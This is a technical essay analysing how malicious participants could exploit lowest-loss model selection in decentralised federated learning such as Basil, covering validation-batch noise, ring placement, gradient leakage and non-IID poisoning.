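# Whether Byzantine models can fool lowest-loss selection on local validation data

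## How a node picks the lowest-loss model

Decentralised federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one machine-learning model without handing over their data. In ordinary federated learning, a central server sends out a model, collects the changes that participants make to it, and combines them. The decentralised kind has no server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a network in which each participant, or node, trains a little on its own data and then exchanges models directly with a few neighbours. Usually the node averages the models it receives with its own. In some methods, it instead tests each received model on a small sample of its own data and continues from the one that does best. The question is whether a malicious participant can get a harmful model through such a test.

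A model here is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples, so lower is better. The expected loss is the average loss over the whole distribution from which a node's data come. No node has the whole distribution, so a node estimates the expected loss on a mini-batch, which is a small random sample of its data (80 images, for example). The node trains the model in gradient steps. In each step, it uses a mini-batch to compute which small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, then moves the parameters a short way in that direction. The learning rate controls how far they move.

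Avent and colleagues define data as IID (independent and identically distributed) when a mini-batch at any node is statistically the same as a random draw from everyone's data pooled together. Real data are often non-IID. People write the same letters with different strokes, kangaroos rarely appear in photographs taken outside Australia, and two users may attach different labels to the same thing. When data are IID, all honest nodes share one expected loss, so a model with low expected loss for one of them has low expected loss for all. This doesn't follow when data are non-IID, so a test on one node's local data may not show whether a model is good for the others.

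A Byzantine node is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and may collude with others. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 computer science puzzle about reaching agreement when some parties lie. Honest nodes follow the protocol. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) defines their goal as finding a model that minimises the average of the honest nodes' expected losses, so the Byzantine nodes' data do not count.

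### Basil, one turn at a time

The simplest example of lowest-loss selection is Basil, an algorithm that Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr proposed in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. Its nodes form a ring and take turns.

1. Before training, the nodes settle on an order. They exchange identities, sort them, and each runs the same pseudo-random number generator from a common seed (the number of nodes will do), so all arrive at the same shuffled ring with nobody in charge. The order holds for the whole training run.
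2. Each node stores the last S models to reach it, one from each of the S nodes before it in the ring. These are its candidate set. At the very start the store holds only the initial model that all nodes share.
3. When its turn comes, the node draws a mini-batch from its own data, the validation batch, and computes the loss of every candidate on it.
4. It picks the candidate with the lowest loss.
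5. From that candidate it takes one gradient step, on the same mini-batch.
6. It sends the result to the next S nodes, and the turn passes on.

In an example ring of six nodes, nodes 3 and 6 are Byzantine and S is 3. Node 1 holds the latest models from nodes 4, 5 and 6. If their losses on its batch are 1.31, 1.24 and 2.30, node 1 continues from node 5's model, and node 6's model has no effect on it. Node 5 trained after node 4, so its model includes one more honest training step, which is roughly why one would expect the most recent honest model to have the lowest loss.

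Elkordy and colleagues write the choice as

$$\bar{x} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{N}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,l(y, \zeta)\,]$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the candidate set, $\zeta$ a random sample of the node's data, $l(y,\zeta)$ the loss of candidate $y$ on that sample, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the samples the node might have drawn. The expression "arg min" picks out the candidate for which this average is smallest. So the formula ranks candidates by expected loss, which no node can calculate. What a node actually runs is

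$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{N}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} l(y, z_j)$$

with $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the $m$ examples in one validation batch. Elkordy and colleagues are open about the substitution and call the batch version sufficient on the strength of their experiments. Their convergence theorem, however, is about the first formula, and an attacker only has to win under the second.

A larger batch would bring the two closer, but testing the candidates would take longer. In the paper's timing runs, on a small image classifier with 117,706 parameters and S = 10, testing already took 0.019 seconds per turn, about three times as long as the gradient step, which took 0.006 seconds.

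Basil's rule also keeps only the model with the lowest loss. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the q = 1 case of a rule that averages the q lowest-loss candidates. Its own method normally uses q = 33, so a single Byzantine model among those kept makes up about 3% of the average, whereas in Basil it would be the whole result. A Basil node also cannot fall back on its own previous model, which is not among the candidates (UBAR, an earlier decentralised method, does compare against it). The rule always selects a candidate, so a node with only bad candidates takes the one with the lowest loss.

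### Why the number of stored models matters

The test works only if at least one candidate model is honest. Setting S to one more than the number of Byzantine nodes in the ring guarantees this, because even if all of them come directly before an honest node, the remaining candidate is honest. With 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, each node must receive, store and test 34 models per turn, and the communication, storage and computation all grow in proportion to S. Elkordy and colleagues therefore allow a smaller S and accept a small risk that no candidate is honest.

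The event to avoid is S Byzantine nodes in a row. Write N for the number of nodes and b for the number of Byzantine ones. If the ring order is random, the chance that S given consecutive places all hold Byzantine nodes is b/N times (b − 1)/(N − 1) and so on, for S factors. Adding this up over the N places where such a run could start gives an upper limit on the risk:

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; N \cdot \frac{b}{N} \cdot \frac{b-1}{N-1} \cdots \frac{b-S+1}{N-S+1}$$

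For 100 nodes with 33 Byzantine, this comes to about 9 in 100 at S = 6, about 5.3 in 10,000 at S = 10, and about 4 in 10 million at S = 15. At S = 2 the formula gives a number above 10, which is the expected number of places in the ring where two Byzantine nodes stand side by side, not a probability. In the simulations of Elkordy and colleagues, every run with S = 2 failed.

An unlucky run of Byzantine nodes leaves the next honest node with only Byzantine models to choose from. Whatever that node sends on descends from one of them, and no honest model from before the run reaches the nodes after it. Because the order of the nodes never changes, this happens in every round.

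But the bound covers only whether an honest model is among the candidates, not whether the node picks it, so "4 in 10 million" is not the chance that an attack succeeds. The shuffle happens once, while each honest node picks a model at every turn. Over 500 rounds, the length of the runs by Sinha and colleagues, 67 honest nodes make 33,500 choices. Nearly all of those choices involve a Byzantine candidate. At S = 10, an honest node has on average 3.3 Byzantine candidates among its ten, and the chance that it has none is about 1.4%. Going to S = 15 makes the bound over a thousand times smaller, but it also raises the average number of Byzantine candidates to five.

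The bound also depends on random placement. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that the threat model should include the choice of which nodes to compromise. They worked with networks of 50 nodes, 5 of them Byzantine, and computed the positions from which malicious models would reach honest nodes most heavily. In a network with a dense core and a sparse edge, the same attack reduced the honest nodes' accuracy by 13.1 percentage points with random placement and 20.8 with chosen placement. A backdoor, which affects a model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has marked, worked on 17.0% of marked test images with random placement and 60.6% with chosen placement.

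The nodes in those experiments averaged their neighbours' models and did not run Basil, so the effect sizes don't apply to Basil, but I think a simple form of the worry still does.

Anyone who knows the identities and the seed can compute the ring order in advance. An attacker who can then choose which nodes to break into can pick ten consecutive ones instead of relying on chance. The shuffle protects the ring only if the attacker's nodes are fixed before the order is known.

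### What a Byzantine node may do

In Basil's pseudocode, an asterisk stands for the model that a Byzantine node sends, which can be any vector of the right length. For one of their attacks, the hidden attack, Elkordy and colleagues also assume that the Byzantine nodes can see all the honest models. The attacker sends a model that is close to the honest average but has a large change in one parameter.

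Byzantine nodes cannot forge identities or invent new ones. Sinha and colleagues note that a candidate set therefore contains at most one model per sender. Without that restriction, the count b would be meaningless, because one attacker could pose as ten neighbours.

*Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which Byzantine nodes may also equivocate, meaning they send different things to different receivers, and only cryptographic authentication limits them. Basil's pseudocode has each node send one model to all S successors. But none of the six steps makes the successors compare what they received, so a Byzantine node that tailored a separate model to each of them would go unnoticed.

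The receiver draws its validation batch on its own turn, after the candidates have arrived, so a sender normally cannot fit a model to that exact batch. With IID data it may not need to, because a Byzantine node can test its model on its own data, which is of the same kind, as often as it likes before sending. The experiments with Basil divide the training images equally among all 100 nodes, including the Byzantine ones, but none of the attacks in the main experiments involves such testing. The attacks are random numbers, flipped signs and the hidden attack. The hidden attack targets distance-based rules, which reject models whose parameters lie far from some reference.

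Basil needs only one honest candidate around a node, which could be one among 34. *Screen Before You Fetch* assumes that honest neighbours form a majority in every neighbourhood, a common condition for rules that compare models with one another. A loss-based rule is appealing, in training with or without a server, because a good test can find a single good model among bad ones, but the rule depends entirely on that test.

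### Three meanings of "fooled"

If node 6 in the earlier six-node ring sends a model whose loss on node 1's batch is 1.22, just below the 1.24 of node 5's model, node 1 continues from node 6's model. The attacker has then fooled the rule in the narrowest sense, called *selection*, which means that a Byzantine model had the lowest loss and the node picked it.

Selecting a Byzantine node's model is not always harmful. A Byzantine node can send a good model, as it does for the first 20 rounds of the hidden-attack experiments. Sinha and colleagues also ran Basil over links that add random noise to every model in transit, and it frequently selected the hidden attackers' models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Basil still did better than when the attackers sent random vectors, because a model near the honest average carries less accumulated noise than the honest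 models do.

*Local harm* means that the selecting node ends up with a worse model than if it had continued from the best honest candidate. "Worse" normally means higher expected loss on that node's own data distribution. A backdoor has to be measured separately because it can leave the expected loss on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

*Spread* means that the models of other honest nodes get worse. Node 2 selects from the models of nodes 5, 6 and 1, and node 1's model is now derived from node 6's. If the damage shows up in the loss on node 2's batch, node 2 can take node 5's model instead, which stops the damage from spreading further along that path. If it doesn't show up, node 2 may copy the damage in full. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that on a ring of nodes that average their models, a backdoor survived for only some hops from its source. Basil copies entire models instead of averaging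 them, so only the honest gradient steps along the way can reduce the attacker's contribution.

With non-IID data, a model may perform very well for node 1 but poorly for every other node. It can then spread through node 1 without harming that node.

In their main experiments, Elkordy and colleagues report the lowest test accuracy among the honest nodes. This is a demanding test for local harm and its spread on ordinary inputs. It does not measure how often a node selected a Byzantine model, and a model with high accuracy could still contain a backdoor.

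## How small validation batches misrank models

When a node tests two models on 80 images, the worse model sometimes gets the lower loss because those images happen to suit it. This happens even when every node is honest. A short calculation shows how large this risk is and what an attacker could gain from it.

### Two models on one batch

Let $g$ be the better model and $w$ the worse one. On any example $z$, the loss of $w$ exceeds that of $g$ by

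$$d(z) = l(w,z) - l(g,z)$$

which may be negative. Over the whole data distribution, this difference has an average $\Delta$, the true gap in expected loss. It also has a standard deviation $s$, which measures how much the difference varies from one example to the next. The node sees only the average of $d$ over a batch of $B$ examples.

If the examples are independent draws, that average has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{B}$, and for a batch of reasonable size it roughly follows a bell curve. The node prefers $w$ when the average falls below zero, so

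$$P(\text{worse model wins}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{B}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

In an illustrative case, the gap is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With 80 examples, the noise in the average is 0.056, slightly more than the gap, and the node picks the worse model about 19% of the time. With 320 examples, the noise halves and the error rate drops to about 4%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 540 examples.

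In Basil's main experiments, each of the 100 nodes has 500 CIFAR-10 images. A node that tested on all 500 would still have a 1.3% chance of misranking this pair. The table gives the probability of misranking for other gaps, with $s$ fixed at 0.5.

| True gap | B = 20 | B = 80 | B = 320 | B = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 19% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 4% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
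| 0.20 | 4% | 0.02% | negligible | negligible |

The batch size needed for a given error rate grows with the square of $s/\Delta$, so halving the gap $\Delta$ requires four times as many examples.

The node ranks models more accurately because it tests them all on the same batch. Two trained models tend to fail on the same hard images, and this shared difficulty cancels when the node compares their losses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on ranking entries in machine-learning competitions, uses paired comparisons because they have far more statistical power when the entries' losses are strongly correlated. Suppose each model's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across images and the two losses have a correlation of 0.875. Then $s$ is 0.5, as in the example. If the node tested each model on a separate batch of 80 images, the error rate would be 38% instead of 19%.

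### More candidates, more lucky scores

A node that picks the lowest of ten candidates' noisy validation losses tends to pick one that noise has pushed down. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. The option with the best estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are each worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, but the best of the three estimates averages 0.85.

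Suppose an honest model now competes on a batch of 80 with five rivals, each with a true loss 0.05 higher. Five was the average number of Byzantine candidates at S = 15 in the earlier 100-node ring. If the errors in the five loss differences are independent, the best rival's measured loss is on average 0.015 lower than the honest model's, and the chance that at least one rival beats the honest model is 64%. With three such rivals, about the average at S = 10, the chance is 46%. So a larger S also gives Byzantine nodes more chances to get a low measured loss by luck.

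The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. The three versions of the five-rival case below all use $s$ = 0.5 for each comparison with the honest model.

| Errors | Best rival's average apparent gap | Chance that a rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| The five rivals are identical | 0.050 worse | 19% |
| All six models' scores have independent errors | 0.004 worse | 46% |
| The five differences from the honest model have independent errors | 0.015 better | 64% |

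Identical rivals all get the same score, so together they have only one chance of beating the honest model. When all six scores are independent, a lucky score for the honest model makes it harder for every rival to beat, so the five comparisons are correlated. The 64% case arises when each rival is the honest model plus its own unrelated change, because all six models then share the honest model's luck and it cancels out of the comparisons.

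Honest models in a ring are similar, often only a gradient step or two apart, so their errors on a batch should be strongly correlated. Six honest candidates therefore have little more chance than one of scoring well by luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that independently developed image classifiers make very similar predictions, and that this similarity lets a test set survive more reuse before its scores become misleading. That similarity comes from the habits of honest developers, but colluding Byzantine nodes can send models that differ from one another, which gives them more chances to score well by luck.

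Luck matters less as the true gap between models grows. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed some simulated figures that were wrong because of a programming error, and the expected disappointment still shrank as the options' true values moved apart.

### Which errors an attacker can use

Most misranking only wastes effort. If a node picks an honest model that is three steps old instead of the newest one, the ring loses only the work of those three steps.

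Noise is also very unlikely to get a grossly bad model selected. In the six-node example earlier, node 6's model had a loss of 2.30, about what a model gets by guessing evenly among ten classes, against 1.24 for the best honest candidate. Even if $s$ were as large as 2, a model whose true loss was 1.06 higher would win on a batch of 80 only about once in a million comparisons. The bell curve is not reliable that far into its tail, but the chance is tiny in any case. Tests with random vectors or flipped signs therefore reveal little about sampling error, because such models are too bad to win by luck.

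An attacker could exploit the noise by sending models that are only slightly worse than the honest one. A less obvious option is to raise $s$ by sending a model that is much better than the honest one on some examples and much worse on others. The formula implies that, at a gap of 0.05 and a batch of 80, raising $s$ from 0.5 to 2 increases the attacker's chance of winning from 19% to 41%.

The bell curve can also understate the risk. Blum and Hardt warn that it fits poorly when losses bunch up near zero, which is common late in training, when a model gets most examples right. Consider a model whose loss is 0.1 lower than the honest model's on 99% of examples and 15 higher on the remaining 1%. Its true average loss is about 0.05 higher. For a batch of 80, the formula puts its chance of winning at 38%, but it wins whenever the batch contains none of the rare examples, which happens 45% of the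 time.

Accepting one model whose loss is 0.05 higher could cancel the progress of about 1,300 average training steps. This estimate assumes that honest training lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.00 over 500 rounds, with 67 honest nodes each taking one step per round, so the average step lowers the loss by about 0.00004. It probably overstates the lasting harm, because early steps lower the loss far more than late ones and training may repair fresh damage quickly.

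The bigger uncertainty is whether the damage accumulates. A node that receives a slightly damaged model usually also holds older, undamaged ones. If attackers keep damaging the same line of models, the gap to the undamaged candidates widens to 0.1 and then 0.2, which a batch of 80 is almost always enough to detect. But if every candidate in a node's store descends from a damaged model, the node has no undamaged model for comparison, and the attacker can start again from this lower standard. It is an open question whether this could happen often enough to matter in a ring like Basil's, and Basil's main experiments don't test it.

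### What Basil's own results suggest

Basil's experiments contain indirect evidence of misranking. Elkordy and colleagues compare Basil with plain ring training, in which each node continues from its predecessor's model without testing any models. When there are no attackers, plain ring training reaches higher accuracy. They attribute the difference to Basil's small validation batch, because of which a node doesn't always choose the latest model and loses the training steps it passes over.

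A simple calculation shows how much misranking could slow training. If all ten candidates are honest and the node picks among them at random, it picks a model from 5.5 places back on average. The model that travels round the ring then contains only one gradient step for every 5.5 turns. For S = 6 the figure is 3.5, and for S = 15 it is 8. Real nodes should do better than random choice, but how much better is hard to say, because the error rate depends on the ratio of $\Delta$ to $s$. Both are tiny for two models one step apart, since their losses are similar on almost every image.

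Elkordy and colleagues also found that training converges more slowly as S grows, which fits this model. They conjecture the same cause, that noise in training keeps nodes from always selecting the closest honest model. They ran this comparison under the hidden attack, so a larger S also brought in more Byzantine candidates. The slowdown could come from passing over honest steps, from selecting the attackers' models, or both.

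There is another possible reason for choosing an older model, one that involves no sampling error. A gradient step computed on a small batch can raise the expected loss. Basil's proof claims that an honest step lowers the expected loss, or at least doesn't raise it, if the learning rate is at least $1/L$, where $L$ limits how sharply the loss curves. But the inequality in the proof points the other way when one rearranges it. It guarantees this only if the learning rate is at most

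$$\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\nabla f$ is the true gradient and $\sigma^2$ the limit on the variance of the batch gradient. Near the end of training the true gradient is small, and so is this limit. An older model may then really be the better one, and a node that picks it has made no mistake. Still, plain ring training keeps every step and does better, so on balance the skipped steps seem to have been worth having.

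Elkordy and colleagues do not report how often a node picked the wrong model. The only batch size they state is 80, for Basil+, a version that runs several smaller rings in parallel. When all 400 Basil+ nodes take part, each has only 125 images, so a validation batch covers almost two thirds of a node's data.

### Tests at different batch sizes

Studies of other loss-based rules compare batch sizes more directly. The best-known comparison, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), tests *Zeno*, a method for training with a central server. The server draws a few examples and scores each worker's proposed update to the model by how much it lowers the loss on those examples, minus a penalty for the update's size. It then averages the highest-scoring updates.

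Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers. In the runs where they varied the size of the validation batch, 8 of the workers computed their updates from wrong labels. Larger batches helped slightly, and a batch of a single image still worked. But with 8 faulty workers, averaging all the updates without any validation test also performed well, because the honest majority cancelled out the faulty updates. These runs therefore can't show how accurately a small batch ranks updates.

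The runs with 12 faulty workers are more informative. Zeno used a batch of four images and clearly beat plain averaging and two other robust rules. Four images were evidently enough to detect many updates that were computed from wrong labels or had their signs reversed. Unlike Basil, Zeno also averages several updates, so a single ranking error has less effect.

Xie and colleagues go further and argue that one example is enough in theory, because their convergence bound does not contain the variance of the score. They derive the bound by averaging over all the batches the server might have drawn while holding the selected updates fixed. But the batch determines which updates the server selects, so this averaging leaves out the bias that Smith and Winkler describe.

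With a validation batch of one image, the server can choose a harmful update every time. Suppose 10 of 11 workers are faulty and the server keeps only the top-scoring update, which Zeno's conditions allow. Each faulty worker targets a different one of ten image classes, sending an update that helps a great deal on that class but does more harm in total on the other nine. Whichever image the server draws, the update made for its class scores best, and the model gets worse on average. A batch of 80 has about eight images from each class and would expose most such updates.

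Later experiments give a mixed picture:

- *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) studied a server that relies on a small set of trusted images while 60% of participants train on flipped labels. With 1,500 trusted images, the best accuracy was 91.3%, and with 100 it was still 89.4%. The set had to include every class, and its size mainly affected how stable the later rounds were.
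- *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) tested a server-side defence on a diabetes dataset against one participant that sent reversed gradients. About 250 validation samples did as well as larger sets.
- *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (2026) comes closest to the decentralised setting. Each node learns how far to trust its neighbours' models on CIFAR-10, using part of its own data. With about 50 validation examples, the nodes could not judge their neighbours reliably and mostly relied on themselves. Setting aside 20% of a node's data instead of 5%, so roughly 200 examples, worked best.

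These results fit the formula. Reversed gradients and flipped labels create large gaps, which small batches can detect. The gaps between reasonable neighbours are small, so deciding which neighbour is more useful takes more data. *VARS-FL* (2026), which scores participants by the change in loss on a shared validation set, found that the mix of classes in the set hardly mattered, provided the set was large enough for changes in loss to stand out from sampling noise.

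*Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) provides similar evidence from outside federated learning. It tests candidate prompts for a language model on small validation batches. Final accuracy was best with 200 examples and second best with 50, so the batch size mattered little. Yet with an older version of the method, the prompt that scored highest in validation was not always the best on the test set. A search can therefore reach a good result even if many of its intermediate choices are wrong. This is reassuring when the candidates come from an honest process, but much less so when an attacker chooses them to exploit those errors.

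These experiments report final performance, which reflects misranking only indirectly. A simulation could easily measure misranking directly by recording each node's choice, testing all of its candidates on a large separate dataset, and counting how often the node passed over the best one. Cases with noise added to the models in transmission, or with unequal data across nodes, would need separate counts.

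### Using the same data twice

Basil nodes use the same batch to select a model and then train it. Basil's convergence proof relies on the batch being independent of the model being trained, which would hold if nodes ranked candidates by expected loss. In practice, the choice of model depends on the batch, so the two are not independent. Reusing the batch doesn't make the selection less accurate, since selection happens before training.

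Using the same batch for selection and training matters most when a harmful model is selected by luck. For example, a node could select a model that performs terribly on trucks because the batch contains none. The node then takes a gradient step on that same batch, which contains no information about how to repair the fault. Drawing a second batch for the training step would remove the dependence and add almost no computation.

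Reusing training data does not always distort selection much. *Federated Learning Can Find Friends That Are Advantageous* (2024) proposes a method that weights each participant's update by testing the result on a target participant's data. The method behaved almost the same with that participant's training data as with separate validation data, although the paper calls this evidence preliminary. *Train on Validation* (2018) examines training that also samples some of the validation examples. A little such sampling caused negligible bias, but once the model began to overfit those examples, the choice between models became unreliable.

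Repeated selection on a *fixed* set is more dangerous, and Blum and Hardt show how an attacker can exploit it. In a typical competition, participants submit predicted labels for a test set, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on a hidden part of it. The attack works with no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no labels and note the score of each.
2. Keep the lists that did no worse than chance. By luck, each agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not.
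3. For every example, submit the majority vote of the lists that remain.

The vote combines many small chance gains into a large one. In the simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Feedback makes the error in the scores grow much faster with the number of submissions. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on $n$ examples, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. With the voting attack, the error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the first error by about 40% and multiplies the second by ten.

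Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an attacker can get around the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, and calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the few scores the Ladder publishes.

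A margin would also be awkward to add to Basil. The Ladder compares each new entry with the best one so far, but a Basil node has no model it already trusts. If it favored the most recent candidate by a margin, it would often be favoring a Byzantine node's model.

Basil reduces this risk by using fresh batches, so a model that wins by chance on one batch has to do so again on the next node's batch, or at the same node a round later. In the 19% example, three independent batches would all favour the worse model only 0.6% of the time. If a node reused a fixed batch, any pair it misranked would stay misranked. Zeno's server also draws new samples in every round, after the updates arrive. *Zeno++* (2019) gives up some of this protection for speed. Its server judges incoming updates using a gradient calculated from validation data and refreshes that gradient only when idle, so several updates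 may be judged on the same sample.

But a Basil node draws every batch from the same 500 images. At 80 images per turn, it uses each one about 80 times over 500 rounds. Averaging over many batches therefore brings the measured loss closer to the loss on those 500 images, not to the expected loss. If the wrong model has the lowest loss on those images, averaging over more batches will not correct the ranking.

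An attacker might also learn something about these images. Basil nodes do not publish their losses, so the leaderboard attack does not apply directly. However, each node sends out the model it selected minus the learning rate times the gradient on its batch. An attacker who has the selected model and knows the learning rate can recover that gradient exactly from the difference between the two models. The node has already used that batch by then, but it will use the same images again, and the gradient carries information about them. Over hundreds of rounds, colluding attackers could collect many such gradients and look for models that do well specifically on that node's images. Basil's experiments do not include such an attack, so how much it would gain is unknown.

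## Models that fit one node's data and harm the others

A model can have a very low loss on one node's data and a very high loss on the other nodes' data. If a Byzantine node sends such a model to the node whose data it fits, lowest-loss selection picks it even without sampling error. A larger validation batch only makes this choice more certain, because the harmful model has the lower loss on that node's data.

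### An example with two classes

Suppose the task is to sort images into two classes, and an honest model gives the right class a probability of 0.8 on every image. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so the honest model's loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, on every image. A malicious model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 regardless of the image. Its loss is 0.010 on images of class 1 and 4.605 on images of class 2.

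If a fraction $p$ of the validation batch belongs to class 2, the malicious model's loss on the batch is

$$0.010 + 4.595\,p$$

This is below 0.223 when $p$ is below 0.046, so the malicious model has the lower loss whenever more than about 95% of the batch is class 1. In a batch of 80, that means at most three images of class 2.

A node with balanced data almost never draws such a batch. It would have to draw at most three images of class 2 where it expects 40, which has a chance of about 7 in 10²⁰. The chance rises quickly as the node's data become less balanced.

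| Class 1 in the node's data | Malicious model's expected loss there | Chance it wins on a batch of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.31 | practically zero |
| 80% | 0.93 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.5% |
| 95% | 0.24 | 43% |
| 98% | 0.10 | 92% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 100% |

At 90% and 95%, the malicious model wins only if the batch happens to favour it. At 98% it is the better model for this node's own data, with an expected loss of 0.10 against 0.223, and a batch of 320 would raise its chance of winning from 92% to over 99%. By the definition given earlier, the node has suffered no local harm. It can no longer recognise class 2, but this has little effect on the node as long as it rarely meets such images. Other nodes are harmed if they inherit the model.

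The malicious model's advantage comes partly from its confidence. The honest model classifies every image correctly, since 0.8 is more than one half, while the malicious one gets every image of class 2 wrong. A node that compared accuracy instead of loss would prefer the honest model if its batch contained even one image of class 2. But if the node has no such images, the two models tie on accuracy.

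The 95% threshold also depends on how good the honest model is. Among models that give the same answer for every image, the best one for a node gives each class a probability equal to its share of the node's data. Its expected loss is then the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$. This is zero for a node with a single class and 2.30 for a node with ten equally common ones. If the honest model's loss is 0.5 instead of 0.223, a node with about 80% of its images in one class is already vulnerable. Early in training, when even honest models have high losses, an attacker needs much less skew in the data.

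### What the attacker needs to know

With non-IID data, the attacker in the example needs to know only which classes the victim has, without seeing any of the victim's images. It might guess the classes from the node's location or from what the organisation that runs it does. It might also infer them from the models the node sends out, because a training step on images of one class raises the model's output for that class.

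With IID data, an attacker has no skew to exploit. A model that is bad for the shared distribution has a high expected loss at every honest node, so it can be reliably selected at one of them only by fitting that node's particular images. An attacker who had those images could train a model to memorise them and give wrong answers on everything else. Because a Basil node keeps reusing its 500 images, a model that had memorised them all would be selected at nearly every turn. Getting the images is difficult, but an attacker could break into the node or try to reconstruct them from the gradients discussed in the previous section.

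Basil's convergence proof does not cover either case. It assumes IID data and ranks the candidates by expected loss, with the newest honest model lowest, the older honest models next and every Byzantine model highest. Elkordy and colleagues argue for the order of the honest models but write only that the Byzantine models' "expected loss is supposed to be higher". A model that has memorised the node's images does have a higher expected loss, as the proof assumes, but the node still selects it because it tests the candidates on those same images.

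An attacker can also build a model that is better than the honest ones on average and still harmful. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (García Trillos, Akash and colleagues, 2024) describes this for FedCBO, a serverless method in which each node takes a weighted average of the models it receives. Each model's weight is proportional to $e^{-\alpha L}$, where $L$ is its loss on the node's own data. As $\alpha$ grows, nearly all the weight goes to the model with the lowest loss, so lowest-loss selection is the extreme case of this rule.

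In a label-flipping attack, the attacker relabels its own pictures of dogs as cats, leaves the other classes alone, trains on the result and sends out the model. In the paper's illustration, an honest node A receives models from an honest node B and a malicious node C, and C has more training data than B. C's model is much worse on dogs, but the extra data make it better on every other class, so its average loss on A's data can be as low as B's or lower. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and an honest model has a loss of 0.50 on each. A malicious model with a loss of 0.20 on nine classes and 3.00 on the tenth has an average loss of 0.48, so A selects it over the honest model.

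This attack works on IID data and requires no knowledge of the victim's images, but the attacker's model must beat the honest ones on most classes. That might be easier than it sounds in Basil, because each honest node takes only one gradient step per turn, while an attacker could start from the newest honest model and train it for as many steps as time allows. The closest published evidence to an attack of this kind on Basil comes from García Trillos and colleagues, who report that label flipping damages FedCBO in experiments.

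A limited literature search found no experiment that tests lowest-loss selection against a model fitted to a node's data. Elkordy and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues attacked Basil only with models that were not fitted this way. For strongly non-IID data, the arithmetic is convincing without an experiment, since anyone can build a model that always outputs one class. For IID data, the attack could fail in more ways, because the attacker has to obtain the node's images and the model has to be large enough to memorise them while doing badly on similar ones.

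### After the node selects the model

The selecting node's own gradient step repairs very little of the malicious model. In the simplest version of that model, a single adjustable number sets the 0.99. On a batch with only class 1, a step at Basil's starting learning rate of 0.03 slightly raises the loss on class 2. Even a step on a balanced batch would lower that loss by only about 0.015, from 4.605 to 4.590. A step does more than this in a real network, where many parameters affect each output, but Basil's learning rate also falls during training, to about a sixteenth of its starting value by round 500.

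Whether such a model harms other nodes depends on the next nodes in the ring. In the six-node ring described earlier, nodes 3 and 6 are Byzantine and each node chooses among the last three models. Suppose that node 1 has only images of class 1, the other honest nodes have balanced data, and node 6 sends out the model that always favours class 1.

1. Node 1 compares this model with those of nodes 4 and 5. It measures losses of 0.010, 0.223 and 0.223 and continues from node 6's model.
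2. Node 1 sends the result to nodes 2, 3 and 4.
3. Node 2 compares the models of nodes 5, 6 and 1. On a balanced batch, those of nodes 6 and 1 have losses of about 2.31, so node 2 continues from node 5's model.
4. Node 4 has the models of nodes 1, 2 and 3, and continues from node 2's.

The harm stops at node 1 because node 2 has different data and an honest model to choose instead. With IID data, a model that had memorised node 1's images would also stop at node 1, because node 2 tests it on other images.

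The attack still harms node 1. No node continues from its model, so its training step is lost, and if the attack succeeds in every round, its data never contribute to any node's model. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) describes a similar attack, the sandtrap, which isolates one user so that the victim and the other honest users learn nothing from each other. The paper demonstrates its attacks on Self-Centered Clipping, which limits how far a received model can pull a node away from its own, so they are not direct evidence about Basil. Basil returns the model that each node holds after the last round, so an attacker who fools node 1 only on its final turn still leaves it with the bad model permanently.

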